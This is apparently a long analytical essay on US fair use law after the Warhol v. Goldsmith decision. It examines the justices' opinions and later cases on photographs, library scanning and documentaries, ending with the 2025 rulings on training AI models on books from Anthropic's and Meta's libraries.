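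When Sotomayor first quoted the *Campbell* test, she stopped at "different character" and left out the part about new meaning. She discussed the omitted words much later in the opinion, treating them as Souter's paraphrase of Leval's article rather than as the test. Ochoa, who agreed with her about who should win, called this sleight of hand. He also noticed that Souter had asked how far "the new work" was transformative, while Sotomayor asked about the purpose of "the use at issue".

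Sotomayor's argument from the rest of *Campbell* was much better. 2 Live Crew's song clearly had a different meaning and sound from Roy Orbison's. If that had been enough, Souter could have settled the first factor in a paragraph. Instead, he spent pages on whether the song was a parody, and he required satirists to justify their borrowing. Kagan answered that Souter had also said that whether a work targets the original matters less as the work becomes more transformative. That is true, but it does not explain why he discussed parody at such length.

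Kagan was right about the words of *Campbell*, and Sotomayor was right about how Souter applied them. Sotomayor's opinion would have been more honest, and easier for lower courts to use, if she had followed Ochoa's suggestion and held that new meaning makes a work transformative to some degree but does not decide the first factor. The other three factors would still have favored Goldsmith.

Ochoa also accused Sotomayor of contradicting herself about meaning. She told judges to consider what a work can reasonably be taken to mean, as far as this helps determine its purpose, but two paragraphs later wrote that whether a use is transformative cannot depend merely on a critic's or judge's impression. Ochoa asked whether courts were supposed to take opinion polls. The word "merely" removes most of the contradiction. Judges can ask whether an audience could hear a song as mocking another song,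 as Souter did, without deciding whether it is good. But they still have to interpret the works, and Sotomayor made that sound easier than it is.

### The film of the novel

Sotomayor's main objection to the dissent was that its reasoning had no limit. If new expression always made the first factor favor fair use, the factor would favor a film of a novel too, and she could find no precedent for that. Kagan replied in a footnote that the fourth factor already protects novelists, quoting Breyer's observation in *Google* that filming an author's book may mean lost income for the copyright owner. Sotomayor dismissed Breyer's observation as a passing remark.

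Kagan's answer works in principle, because Congress wrote four factors, and a film producer who takes a novel without paying clearly damages the market for film rights, which counts under the fourth. She also objected that Sotomayor had moved market harm into the first factor and so counted it twice. Sotomayor answered that the two factors are related but separate, because the first concerns whether the purposes could substitute for each other and the fourth concerns whether sales or licences would actually suffer.

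Lower-court practice favours Sotomayor's view. According to Ochoa, most lower courts since *Campbell* had treated a finding that a work was transformative as essentially deciding fair use, so owners could not count on the fourth factor to protect them. Ochoa admired much of the dissent but thought that Kagan seemed at times "at war with the very concept of derivative works", and he could not find a way in it to tell a fair adaptation from an ordinary one.

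Kagan had one good reply, which was that a producer who films a novel should do well under a test of whether two works serve the same commercial purpose, because he is selling a different product to different buyers. Sotomayor denied that her test would favour him, but she never said what purpose a novel and its film share. The obvious candidate is "telling the same story to entertain people". That is much broader than "illustrating a magazine story about Prince", so the problem of how specifically to describe a purpose comes up again.

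### Owners who refuse

Sotomayor's solution was for artists to pay for the photographs they want to use. Kagan pointed out that owners sometimes ask for too much and "other times they just say no". Acuff-Rose had refused to deal with 2 Live Crew, and Google and Sun had failed to agree on terms. Without fair use, she wrote, the song and the software might never have reached the public. She accepted that Goldsmith would probably have given Warhol a licence with few conditions, at a price he could easily afford. She was more worried about artists who are not famous, and about owners who use licences to prevent "expression they disapprove of". That worry was realistic, since Sedlik had told the Court in his brief supporting Goldsmith that he turns down artists whose message he dislikes.

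Sotomayor did not really answer this. Ochoa did, using an idea that the law professor Wendy Gordon proposed in 1982. Gordon argued that fair use should apply where there is a market failure, meaning the parties cannot strike a bargain that would benefit the public. Acuff-Rose's refusal was a market failure of this kind. But Ochoa thought there was a working market in reference licences for photographs of musicians, so a court had less reason to excuse someone who did not buy one. That is a reasonable answer on Goldsmith's facts, although the evidence for such a market was thin.

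Fair use helps less when an owner refuses an artist who is not commenting on the picture. The artist can often go elsewhere, since another photographer may have a portrait of the same person. But there may be only one picture of a particular moment, such as Moore's photograph of police dogs in Birmingham. If an illustrator had wanted that scene for a magazine cover and Moore had refused, the illustrator would have had no one else to ask, and the purpose would have been close to Moore's. Sotomayor cared whether copying was necessary, so she might regard the lack of an alternative as a justification, but she did not say so, and Kagan's argument is stronger on this point.

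### Shakespeare, the blues and the pope

The last part of the dissent discusses artists who borrowed from earlier ones. Titian painted his *Venus of Urbino* after Giorgione's sleeping Venus, and Manet's *Olympia* borrows from Titian. Francis Bacon turned Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X into a picture of terror. Kagan imagined the majority telling Bacon that he had merely made a second portrait of the pope to hang on a wall. She predicted that the decision would "stifle creativity of every sort".

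Sotomayor replied that Kagan's claims "will not age well." Copyright expires, and it does not cover ideas or facts. It restricts copying only when the copied material is original expression and the two works are similar enough. Sotomayor thought these limits, together with fair use, accounted for most if not all of Kagan's examples. She remarked that comparing Velázquez's portrait of the pope, from about 1650, with Bacon's 1953 version assumed a copyright lasting 300 years after the artist's death. Ochoa similarly argued that nobody could own the twelve-bar blues, another of Kagan's examples, because a chord pattern of that kind is not protected expression.

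Another of Kagan's examples supports the other side. The Byrds took Bob Dylan's "Mr. Tambourine Man", added a guitar figure inspired by Bach and a beat inspired by the Beatles, and started a new style, folk-rock. But musicians do not need fair use to record a cover, because a compulsory licence lets them record released songs for a fee, and the owner cannot refuse. Folk-rock developed under that system, and Kagan might have argued that painters should have something similar.

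Kagan's best example is Shakespeare. He based *Romeo and Juliet* on a poem that Arthur Brooke had published a few decades earlier, taking its plot and characters and reworking some of its lines. Under today's US copyright term, which generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, Brooke's heirs could have sued. It is hard to see how Shakespeare would have won the first factor under Sotomayor's test, since both works are tragedies about the same lovers, sold for money, and he was not commenting on Brooke. Sotomayor could say that he should have bought a licence, as film producers do. That answer is good enough most of the time, but it depends on the heirs agreeing, and she did not deal with owners who refuse.

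Still, one magazine licence was a weak basis for such sweeping predictions, and Kagan's examples show what copyright law in general could prevent more than what this decision changed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately to tell worried artists that the Court had decided much less than Kagan claimed.

### Paying Goldsmith

Sotomayor discussed payment throughout the majority opinion, although the justices had none to award. She stressed that photographers live on licence fees and that Warhol had sometimes paid such fees. Kagan warned that the ruling would "make our world poorer". Sotomayor replied that "it will not impoverish our world" if the foundation has to pay Goldsmith "a fraction of the proceeds".

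The evidence about licences helped Sotomayor identify the typical use of a celebrity photograph. It did not need to be strong for that purpose, since nobody doubts that magazines buy pictures of musicians. She also used the fees to argue that paying photographers encourages new work, which is the goal of copyright. Kagan made the same argument for artists who use other people's pictures. Quoting Samuel Johnson's line that only a blockhead writes for anything but money, she reasoned that these artists will make less if they cannot sell their work. Neither justice had evidence about how artists or photographers respond to fees. A payment like Goldsmith's $400 would not have stopped Warhol, but the time and expense of finding an owner and negotiating might well put off a less successful artist.

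Ochoa would have treated payment and permission as separate questions. He thought Warhol had probably made all 16 pictures lawfully, to give Vanity Fair a choice, but that reproducing them still used Goldsmith's expression along with Warhol's. He would have awarded her a reasonable royalty, which he put at a few thousand dollars, and required a credit, but he would not have let her stop anyone from printing the pictures. He attributed almost none of the foundation's profit to her photograph, because Condé Nast wanted a Warhol and Warhol could have used any other picture of Prince just as well.

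Judges could come close to this result under existing law by refusing an injunction. Ochoa admitted that this would amount to a compulsory licence created by judges, when Congress had written several into the statute but none for this situation. Such a licence would have suited the facts better than the $10,250 the two sides agreed on in 2024, which was slightly more than Condé Nast's entire fee.

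## The limits of the ruling and later cases outside AI

The Supreme Court ruled on only one fair use factor, as applied to one use of one picture. It did not decide whether Warhol had been entitled to make the Prince Series, or whether the museums and collectors that owned the originals could show or sell them. Gorsuch added in his concurrence that the Court had not decided whether the foundation infringed Goldsmith's copyright, which also depends on whether the two works are substantially similar. The foundation had not asked the justices to review the Second Circuit's finding on similarity.

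### Other uses of the same portrait

Because a court judges each use separately, Orange Prince could be lawful in one publication and infringing in another. The justices gave several examples in the Supreme Court opinions:

| Use of Warhol's portrait | What the justices wrote |
| --- | --- |
| Cover of Condé Nast's 2016 tribute to Prince | The first factor favours Goldsmith |
| Making, showing or selling the originals | No opinion |
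| Art magazine, beside an article about Warhol | The analysis "might be different" |
| Teaching only | This "clearly would affect the analysis" |
| Nonprofit museum display, or a for-profit book on 20th-century art | "might well point to fair use" (Gorsuch's concurrence only) |

Whether printing Orange Prince is fair use depends on why the publisher needs the picture. An article about Warhol has to show his work, so Goldsmith's photograph could not replace it, but an obituary of Prince could use either picture. Profit matters less, since the art book in Gorsuch's example was also commercial.

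Gorsuch, whose concurrence Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, framed the general question as whether the new use substitutes for the copyrighted work or complements it. He relied on the wording of the statute, in which Congress told courts to examine the purpose and character "of the use", not of the artwork. Congress also gave owners the right to transform their own works, so a new look cannot automatically make a copy fair. The fourth factor requires courts to look at the market anyway. On this reading, judges never need to decide whether Warhol made Prince look like an icon, a question Gorsuch thought "so far beyond our competence".

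Gorsuch's test works well for displaying Orange Prince in a museum but less well for selling reproductions in the museum shop. One visitor may buy a poster of it because it is a Warhol, while another buys it because she loves Prince and would have been just as happy with a photograph. Judge Jacobs had suggested in 2021 that a reproduction on a coffee mug competes with other portraits of Prince. Neither Gorsuch nor Sotomayor discussed posters or mugs.

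Judging each use separately also creates uncertainty for artists who have already won. In *Did the Solicitor General Hijack the Warhol v. Goldsmith Case?*, Samuelson (2024) asked whether 2 Live Crew would need to defend its parody again if it put a new version on another album, and whether Richard Prince could sell posters of the paintings that the Second Circuit had found to be fair use in *Cariou*. Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor who had co-written a brief supporting the foundation, wrote that most copyright lawyers before 2023 would have assumed such uses were lawful. The parody example is not very worrying, because a new version would still mock the original and a court would probably reach the same answer. The posters are a real problem, since they might sell to people who would otherwise have bought Cariou's photographs.

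### How the case became smaller

For six years, Goldsmith and the foundation had argued mainly about what Warhol did in 1984. Goldsmith's counterclaim named the 2016 licence as the infringing act, but she also asked the court to stop the foundation from copying or selling any similar Warhol works and to declare that the foundation had no copyright in them.

That last request could have been worth far more than a share of $10,000. Under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, copyright in a work that builds on existing material does not cover any part in which the author used that material unlawfully. Samuelson's example is a writer who proposed a sequel to the *Rocky* films and later sued Sylvester Stallone and MGM, alleging that *Rocky IV* used his ideas. The court held that he had no copyright to enforce because his proposal had infringed the earlier films. If Warhol had infringed in 1984,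 the foundation might likewise have lost its rights in the Prince Series, and Goldsmith could have sold reproductions herself. Museums would also have lost the protection of the rule that lets owners display or resell their copies without permission, because it applies only to copies that were "lawfully made".

None of the judges who wrote opinions in the case mentioned section 103(a). Goldsmith's lawyer had told the Second Circuit that she wanted only some compensation.

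The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, filed a brief supporting Goldsmith. The foundation had asked whether a work of art is transformative when it conveys a new meaning. The government's lawyers instead asked whether the foundation's licensing of the image was transformative, and told the Court that the 1984 pictures were not at issue. They had met lawyers for both sides in May 2022, and the foundation's lawyer wrote to them afterwards to explain why he thought the 1984 pictures were still at issue.

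Goldsmith filed her own brief in August, a week before the government's. In it, she described the 2016 licence as the only use her counterclaim identified and said she did not want to stop anyone from displaying the pictures. She also suggested that Warhol might have made all 16 lawfully, to give Vanity Fair a choice. Sotomayor cited her statements and the oral argument when she noted that Goldsmith had abandoned every claim except those about the 2016 licence and similar future commercial licences.

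Samuelson thinks the government changed the question and that Goldsmith probably followed its lead, preferring a smaller win to the risk of losing everything. She also objects that the government had no real interest in a private dispute, and that the parties and their supporters never had a proper chance to argue about judging each use separately. The government had supported this use-by-use approach with little more than passing remarks in two earlier cases. In one of them, *Campbell*, Souter suggested that a parody used in an advertisement might deserve less indulgence than one sold for its own sake.

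The Court has a good answer to the complaint about the question, because courts normally avoid deciding disputes that the parties have given up. Goldsmith dropped her larger claims, whatever her reasons, and a claim about 1984 was probably too late anyway. Lynch had also written in 2021 that the foundation's licensing, not Warhol's original creation, encroached on Goldsmith's market, although Samuelson notes that he was discussing only the fourth factor.

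Samuelson's complaint about the lack of argument is stronger. The foundation criticised the government's theory in its reply brief, but devoted most of that brief to Goldsmith's separate theory that a copier must have needed to use the original. Many other briefs were about whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. The Court therefore adopted a rule that affects every later use of a fair work without hearing much about the rule's consequences.

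### Is granting a licence a "use"?

In *What's the Use?*, Karol, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, raised a more technical objection. A licence is permission for someone else to use a work and a promise not to sue, so the foundation did not use Goldsmith's photograph when it granted one. Condé Nast used it when it printed the cover. Karol argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the foundation's use was fair if it made no use at all. He found that no judge had addressed the problem and no lawyer seemed to have raised it in the public filings.

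The odd result arose partly because Goldsmith never sued Condé Nast, which had printed and sold the magazine. Under section 106, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to authorise copies as well as to make them. Courts generally treat someone who authorises an infringement as indirectly liable for it, so a judge can ask whether Condé Nast's cover was fair use and, if it was not, hold the foundation responsible for selling permission.

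Karol offers this as one way to rescue the ruling. The other is to assume, without evidence, that the foundation copied the picture when it sent Condé Nast an image file. The first is more convincing because the cover had the same purpose whoever the defendant was, so Sotomayor's reasoning about the first factor still holds.

Karol's point could still matter to picture agencies. Direct infringers are liable even if they did not know they were infringing, but courts usually hold people responsible for someone else's infringement only if they knew about it. If judges took Sotomayor's words literally, an agency might owe damages for unknowingly licensing an infringing picture.

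### What Goldsmith recovered

The trial court entered a judgment on 18 March 2024 on terms the parties had agreed. Goldsmith received $10,250 in damages and profits and almost $11,273 in court costs (Lufkin, 2024, *Warhol Foundation to pay photographer $21,000 as dispute over Prince portraits ends*). Court costs in the United States mostly cover items such as filing fees and transcripts, not lawyers' bills, although Artnet News described the second sum as her legal fees. Goldsmith said she had spent more than $2.5 million on the case, so she recovered less than 1% of it.

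Her late registration of the photograph made this worse, because it ruled out an award of lawyers' fees for the cover. Registering pictures promptly helps most photographers more than a favourable ruling on the first factor does, because few can afford to sue over a $10,000 licence without a claim to fees.

Goldsmith gave up any claim about the making of the Prince Series because the time limit had passed. The court dismissed the foundation's request for a ruling on the series "without prejudice", so the foundation could ask again. In the joint filing, the foundation said that Warhol's creation of the series had been fair use and that nothing in the Supreme Court's opinion undermined that view. No court has since ruled on the question. Samuelson cites a press report that the Supreme Court's ruling may have raised the value of the Prince prints by as much as 40 times.

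### Photographs used as photographs

Since 2023, judges have found it easiest to reject fair use when someone copies a photograph and uses it much as the photographer would have. *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), a Second Circuit case, concerned a picture of a woman and her pet snakes that Jana Romanova had taken for National Geographic. Amilus put the picture on its subscription website without permission. Romanova sued, and Amilus never answered the complaint.

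The trial judge raised fair use on her own initiative and dismissed the case. She reasoned that Romanova had wanted to show people at home with their snakes, while Amilus wanted to show how much pet photography was circulating online. Almost any website could claim a purpose like that for any picture it copied.

Leval wrote the opinion reversing her. He held that a copier does not win the first factor just by using a work to convey a different message, and must also have a justification for copying it. Criticising the original is the obvious justification, but not the only one. Authors Alliance's *Tiger King 2* (2026), a blog post by a group that had supported the Warhol Foundation, notes that Leval used work by Samuelson to identify justifications that courts had accepted outside criticism and comment. A search engine, for instance, copies books to tell people where to find a word. Amilus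 had no such justification, because it had only shown readers Romanova's photograph.

Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with the result on the simpler ground that the trial judge should not have made an argument for a defendant who had not appeared. That would have been enough to decide the case, but Leval evidently wanted to tell judges how to read the 2023 decision. His opinion is the clearest account so far of what Sotomayor meant by "justification".

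The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for several Midwestern states, reached a similar result in *Griner v. King* (2024). Laney Griner owned the photograph behind the "Success Kid" meme, which shows her small son clenching his fist, and had licensed it to companies for advertising. The campaign committee of Steve King, an Iowa congressman, used it in an appeal for donations. A jury found that the committee had infringed but awarded Griner only $750, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The fact that millions of people had copied the picture without paying did not give the committee the right to use it for fundraising.

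Richard Prince's later cases involved gallery art. For his *New Portraits* series, shown in 2014, he copied other people's Instagram posts, added his own comments underneath and printed the results on large canvases. One canvas reproduced Donald Graham's portrait of a Rastafarian man, and another reproduced Eric McNatt's portrait of the musician Kim Gordon. Both photographers sued. Prince's lawyers argued that the series was a comment on social media.

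In May 2023, Judge Sidney Stein refused to rule for Prince without a trial. The Supreme Court's decision was still a week away, so he applied Lynch's 2021 opinion and found that Prince had not changed the photographs enough. In January 2024, shortly before the trials, Prince and his galleries accepted judgments that dismissed their fair use defences and required them to pay at least $650,000 in total damages.

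Prince had won most of *Cariou* with collages in which the photographs were sometimes barely visible, but *New Portraits* kept nearly all of each photograph. The judgments are good evidence that this kind of copying had become too risky to defend. However, the parties agreed to them, so they do not show how a court would apply the Supreme Court's test to a painting.

### Lending whole books

*Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) concerned a nonprofit library that scanned printed books and lent the scans online, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held. The Internet Archive suspended that limit for about twelve weeks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Four large publishers sued over 127 books.

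The trial judge, Koeltl, had ruled for the Warhol Foundation in 2019, but this time he rejected the fair use defence, and the Second Circuit agreed. Judge Beth Robinson wrote that the use was not transformative because people read the Archive's scans for the same reason they read the publishers' books. She disagreed with Koeltl that the Archive's lending was commercial, but the first factor still favoured the publishers because the scans substituted for their books. The Archive's nonprofit status did not change that result, just as the foundation's charitable purposes had not in its own case.

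The ruling on market harm was more debatable. The Archive's experts had studied sales and library lending and found no sign that its scans reduced either. Robinson did not accept this as proof that there was no harm. Publishers already sold ebook licences to libraries, and she reasoned that libraries would have little reason to buy them if they could get free scans instead. Courts approach the fourth factor by considering what would happen if every library did the same, and her prediction is sensible on that basis. But it leaves a copier with very little chance of disproving harm once it has copied a whole book for readers. The Archive announced in December 2024 that it would not take the case to the Supreme Court.

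Copying a whole work can still be fair use. In a 2023 case that Samuelson cites, a federal appeals court in Washington allowed a nonprofit to republish industry standards that government agencies had made part of the law. The nonprofit wanted people to be able to read the law that bound them, whereas the organisations that wrote the standards wanted to set good technical practice. The Archive's scan of a novel has the same purpose as the publisher's edition.

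### The funeral video in *Tiger King*

The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, needed two attempts to apply the Warhol decision to a documentary. Timothy Sepi had worked at the zoo owned by Joe Exotic, the subject of Netflix's 2020 series *Tiger King*. He filmed the funeral of Exotic's husband, Travis Maldonado, and the video streamed live on YouTube. The producers used 66 seconds of it without permission. The full video lasts about 24 minutes, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Tiger King Funeral Clip Ruling Offers Fair Use Road Map* (2026), and the producers cut between Exotic's eulogy and critical remarks by Maldonado's mother.

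Sepi and his company, Whyte Monkee, sued Netflix and its producers over eight videos. The trial court ruled against them in April 2022. It held that Sepi did not own the copyright in seven of the videos because he had made them as an employee, and that using the eighth, the funeral video, was fair (Tenth Circuit, 2026).

In March 2024 the appeals court reversed the fair use ruling. It read Sotomayor's opinion as requiring comment on the copied work itself, and reasoned that the producers had commented on Exotic, not on Sepi's filming. The decision seriously threatened documentary makers, who mostly use old footage to show what happened and seldom comment on the camerawork. Netflix asked for a rehearing with the support of several outside groups, and the court withdrew its opinion.

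On 30 April 2026, the same court ruled for Netflix. It relied on the broad sense of "justification" in Sotomayor's opinion, under which a clearly distinct purpose is normally enough. It held that a copier needs a further reason only when the two purposes are close. Sepi had filmed a memorial, while the producers used the clip to tell a larger story about Exotic and the business of keeping big cats. The court also quoted Sotomayor's footnote that targeting the original work "is not always required", which the judges had given too little weight two years earlier.

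The judges refused to treat documentaries as automatically fair use, and contrasted two older cases. The National Football League won after briefly showing an old Baltimore Ravens logo in films about the team's history. The makers of a documentary on Elvis Presley lost after using long clips of his performances for the same entertainment that the originals offered. A film-maker who shows an entire song because viewers will enjoy it is in a position much closer to the Warhol Foundation's than to Netflix's.

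*Tenth Circuit Roars*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, reports that all four factors favoured Netflix. The video was largely factual and already public, the clip was short, and Sepi and his company had shown no harm to any market. The court also said that in some cases it is so implausible that the use would substitute for the original that a defendant need not bring outside evidence about the market. That makes the defence much cheaper, because an economic expert can cost more than a clip is worth. It is also in tension with Lynch's approach in 2021, when he counted the foundation's failure to offer evidence of market effects against it, although Lynch had evidence that Goldsmith and the foundation both sold portraits of Prince to magazines.

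The weak point in the Tenth Circuit's reasoning is that documentary makers often buy archive footage. Sotomayor inferred the purpose of Goldsmith's photograph partly from how photographers normally license such pictures. A news agency that regularly sells funeral footage to film-makers could argue that its footage has the same purpose as the documentary. Sepi was not in that business, so the ruling gives film-makers less protection against such an agency than against someone like him.

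### The Miles Davis tattoo

In 2021 Sedlik, whose expert evidence had helped Goldsmith, sued Katherine Von Drachenberg, a celebrity tattooist known as Kat Von D. She had tattooed his portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis on a friend's arm, partly by tracing the photograph, and had not charged for it.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the trial judge in Los Angeles reconsidered the fair use question. Samuelson notes that the judge turned from the tattoo's appearance to its purpose, and treated the tattoo and each social media post showing it as separate uses. But in January 2024 the jury cleared Von D after deciding that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph, so she did not need a fair use defence for it.

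The verdict is surprising for a traced portrait. Lynch had ruled that Warhol's silkscreens were similar enough to Goldsmith's photograph without sending the question to a jury. In the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, judges first compare the protected parts of the two works objectively, and a jury then decides whether ordinary people would find their overall feel alike. In January 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the verdict because it would not replace the jurors' impression with its own. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Copyright Win Affirmed in Miles Davis Tattoo Suit (2)* (2026), two of the three judges urged the court to abandon that test.

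On 9 June 2026, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) before a larger panel and threw out the January opinion. The larger panel could make it much harder for artists in the western states to escape liability by persuading a jury that a traced picture has a different feel. Many more of them would then have to rely on fair use, though most portraits drawn from a photograph do not comment on it.

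### Who now needs a licence

The safest prediction is that magazines, websites and political campaigns will need a licence to publish a picture in order to show its subject, and that changing the colours or adding a caption will not help them much. The same now applies to an artist's estate that sells such a picture to a magazine, which is the practical change the Warhol decision made. Before 2021, the foundation could reasonably have expected *Cariou* to protect it.

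The law is less certain for painters who sell a single canvas through a gallery. Jacobs and Gorsuch both suggested that originals raise different questions from reproductions, but Prince's galleries ended up paying in disputes over canvases. No appeals court in these cases applied the 2023 test to an original painting. An artist who hopes to sell prints or license the work for covers later would be wise to buy those rights at the start, when the photographer has less reason to ask for a high price.

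People have the best chance of copying a work without paying when their purpose is very different from the original's and their copy doesn't replace it in the market. Documentary makers and people who build search tools are the usual examples. Authors Alliance expects the *Tiger King* ruling to help companies that copy books to train AI models, because they too can claim a distinct purpose without commenting on any of the books.

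## The first rulings on AI training, 2025

AI companies won two cases with much the same argument in June 2025, ten months before the *Tiger King* ruling. Two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled within two days of each other that Anthropic and Meta, respectively, had made fair use of books by training language models on them. Both judges thought that training served a very different purpose from the books themselves, so they decided the first factor in the companies' favor. But they disagreed about whether a company may use pirated copies and whether large numbers of AI-written books would count as harm to human authors.

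### Where the copying happens

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound. It starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. During training, developers run examples through it, measure how far its predictions are from the real thing, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over again. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, identified copying at roughly four stages:

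1. **Collecting.** Developers download or scan works, convert them to other formats and filter them into datasets. They make several copies along the way, and large developers often keep the datasets for later projects.
2. **Training.** They copy the dataset to fast storage and load it into the computer's memory in batches, which makes more copies, some of them very brief.
3. **The finished model.** Some works may survive in the weights so nearly intact that the model can reproduce them. One image model, given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced an almost exact copy of a portrait from its training data. Anyone who copies those weights is arguably copying the portrait too.
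4. **Use.** The model may produce something very close to a protected work. Many systems also fetch documents, such as news articles, to help answer a question, and so copy those as well.

Since the 2023 decision, courts have had to judge each use of a work separately, so a developer might win on training and lose on the copies it kept in storage. If a court treats downloading and training as one use, a good reason for training excuses the download too; otherwise the developer needs a reason for each. Statutory damages start at $750 per work, so the court's choice can change the damages by billions of dollars for a company that has downloaded millions of books.

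### What the Copyright Office expected

The Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, asked for public comments on AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000. On 9 May 2025 it released its report on training in an unusual "pre-publication" version. The Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed less than 24 hours later, as the law firm Manatt noted in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025). The Office promised a final version soon but had not issued one by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025). Judges do not have to follow the report, though some may find it persuasive.

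The Copyright Office took two main ideas from Sotomayor's opinion: courts must examine different uses separately, and transformation is a matter of degree. But it also wrote that collecting works is rarely a developer's final aim, so a court should consider what the finished model is for. Examining each use separately can conflict with considering the final purpose when a company downloads a book illegally in order to do something lawful with it. The 2023 case is little help here, because the foundation's licence to Condé Nast had only one purpose.

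On the first factor, the Office expected results to vary with the model:

| What the developer trains the model to do | The Office's view |
| --- | --- |
| Research, or a closed task such as content moderation | Most transformative |
| Many general tasks, after training on a large and varied dataset | Often transformative |
| Remove distortion from sound recordings | More transformative than generating music |
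| Generate new recordings for the same listeners | Modestly transformative at best |
| Fetch news articles and summarise them | Less likely to be transformative |
| Generate characters from the animated series it was trained on | Hard to see as transformative |

The music generator is the closest parallel to Orange Prince. Its output may contain much new expression, but the developer sells it to people who want what the original recordings offer.

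The Office rejected two arguments that AI companies often make. The first is that training is "non-expressive" because it only extracts statistics. The Office answered that language models learn how writers choose and arrange words, "the essence of linguistic expression". It added that developers could train image models on pictures from street-view or security cameras, but often choose stock photographs for their better looks. The second argument is that a model learns as a person does. The Office replied that a student may not copy a whole library to learn from it, and that people remember books imperfectly and cannot write at a machine's speed.

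The Office was more sympathetic to developers on the third factor. They normally copy whole works, but the Office accepted that this may be practically necessary for the largest models. It thought such copying would count less against a company whose filters stop users from obtaining the originals. It also thought that knowingly training on pirated works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. On the fourth factor, the Office thought that any "effect" on the market could count, including dilution of markets for works of the same kind, according to the National Law Review.

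### Anthropic's library

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Judge Alsup set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

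Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, though it kept the files. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed publishers once or twice about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files in a central library that it meant to keep for ever. Its engineers chose sets of books from the library to train particular models.

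The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work, because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup assumed in their favour that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, but he still ruled against them on training.

### Alsup's three uses

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training. Alsup cited Sotomayor's opinion for the rule that a court must first work out how many uses there were. He found three: training models, turning bought books into digital files, and building a library from pirated copies.

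He called the training "spectacularly" transformative and "as orthogonal as can be imagined" to the ordinary use of a book. He borrowed "orthogonal" from Sotomayor, who had used it for Warhol's soup cans. He distinguished *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a company had copied material from a legal search tool to train a competing one. He found that the second factor favored the authors, because Anthropic had chosen their books for the quality of the writing.

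On the third factor, Alsup admitted that the authors had a strong point. Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, and Sotomayor had asked for a particularly compelling reason when a copier did not need the particular work. He answered that a model needs billions of words, so if using hundreds of thousands of books is reasonable, using any one of them is "about as reasonable as the next". Publishers had complained to the Copyright Office that fair use should not include a volume discount, and their complaint applies well to this reasoning. Anthropic could not explain why it needed Bartz's novels in particular, just as the foundation could not explain why Warhol needed Goldsmith's photograph. But Sotomayor demanded a compelling reason because the photograph and the silkscreen served the same purpose in a magazine. Alsup had already found that training and reading were almost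 wholly different, so a weaker reason could be enough.

Alsup also found that the fourth factor favoured Anthropic on training. The authors argued that training had deprived them of a new market for training licences. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it.

Scanning the books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and destroyed it when it made the digital one, so the number of copies did not increase. The authors might have preferred to sell Anthropic ebooks at a higher price, but Alsup held that copyright did not entitle them to charge more for a different format.

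Alsup ruled against Anthropic on its library of pirated books, relying on Sotomayor's rule that courts look at what a copier did with a work, not at what it intended. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so the library was a separate use from training, and it replaced copies the company could have bought. All four fair use factors went against Anthropic. Its lawyer had conceded at the hearing that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook.

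Alsup also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it immediately trained on the file and then deleted it. His ruling did not depend on this point.

He also criticised Anthropic for withholding evidence. The company had the burden of proof, but it did not put on the record which books it had used for training, and it took back a spreadsheet that would have helped show this. He therefore held the gaps against the company and refused to approve any other copies its engineers might have made from the library.

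### Meta's downloads

When Chhabria ruled, thirteen authors were suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, over its Llama language models. They included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. The same court issued his ruling as *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) on 25 June.

Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers usually did not own the training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether books improved its models. In spring 2023, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, Meta decided to train on the pirated files. It dropped the licensing talks after confirming that LibGen already had most of the books it could license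 from certain publishers. It later downloaded a second collection, Anna's Archive. The downloads included at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading and training were different uses. But he thought a court must judge the download by its ultimate purpose, so the downloading was highly transformative because training was. Both judges cited the same page of Sotomayor's opinion. Chhabria gave an example: if a researcher downloaded books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries, that would almost certainly be fair use.

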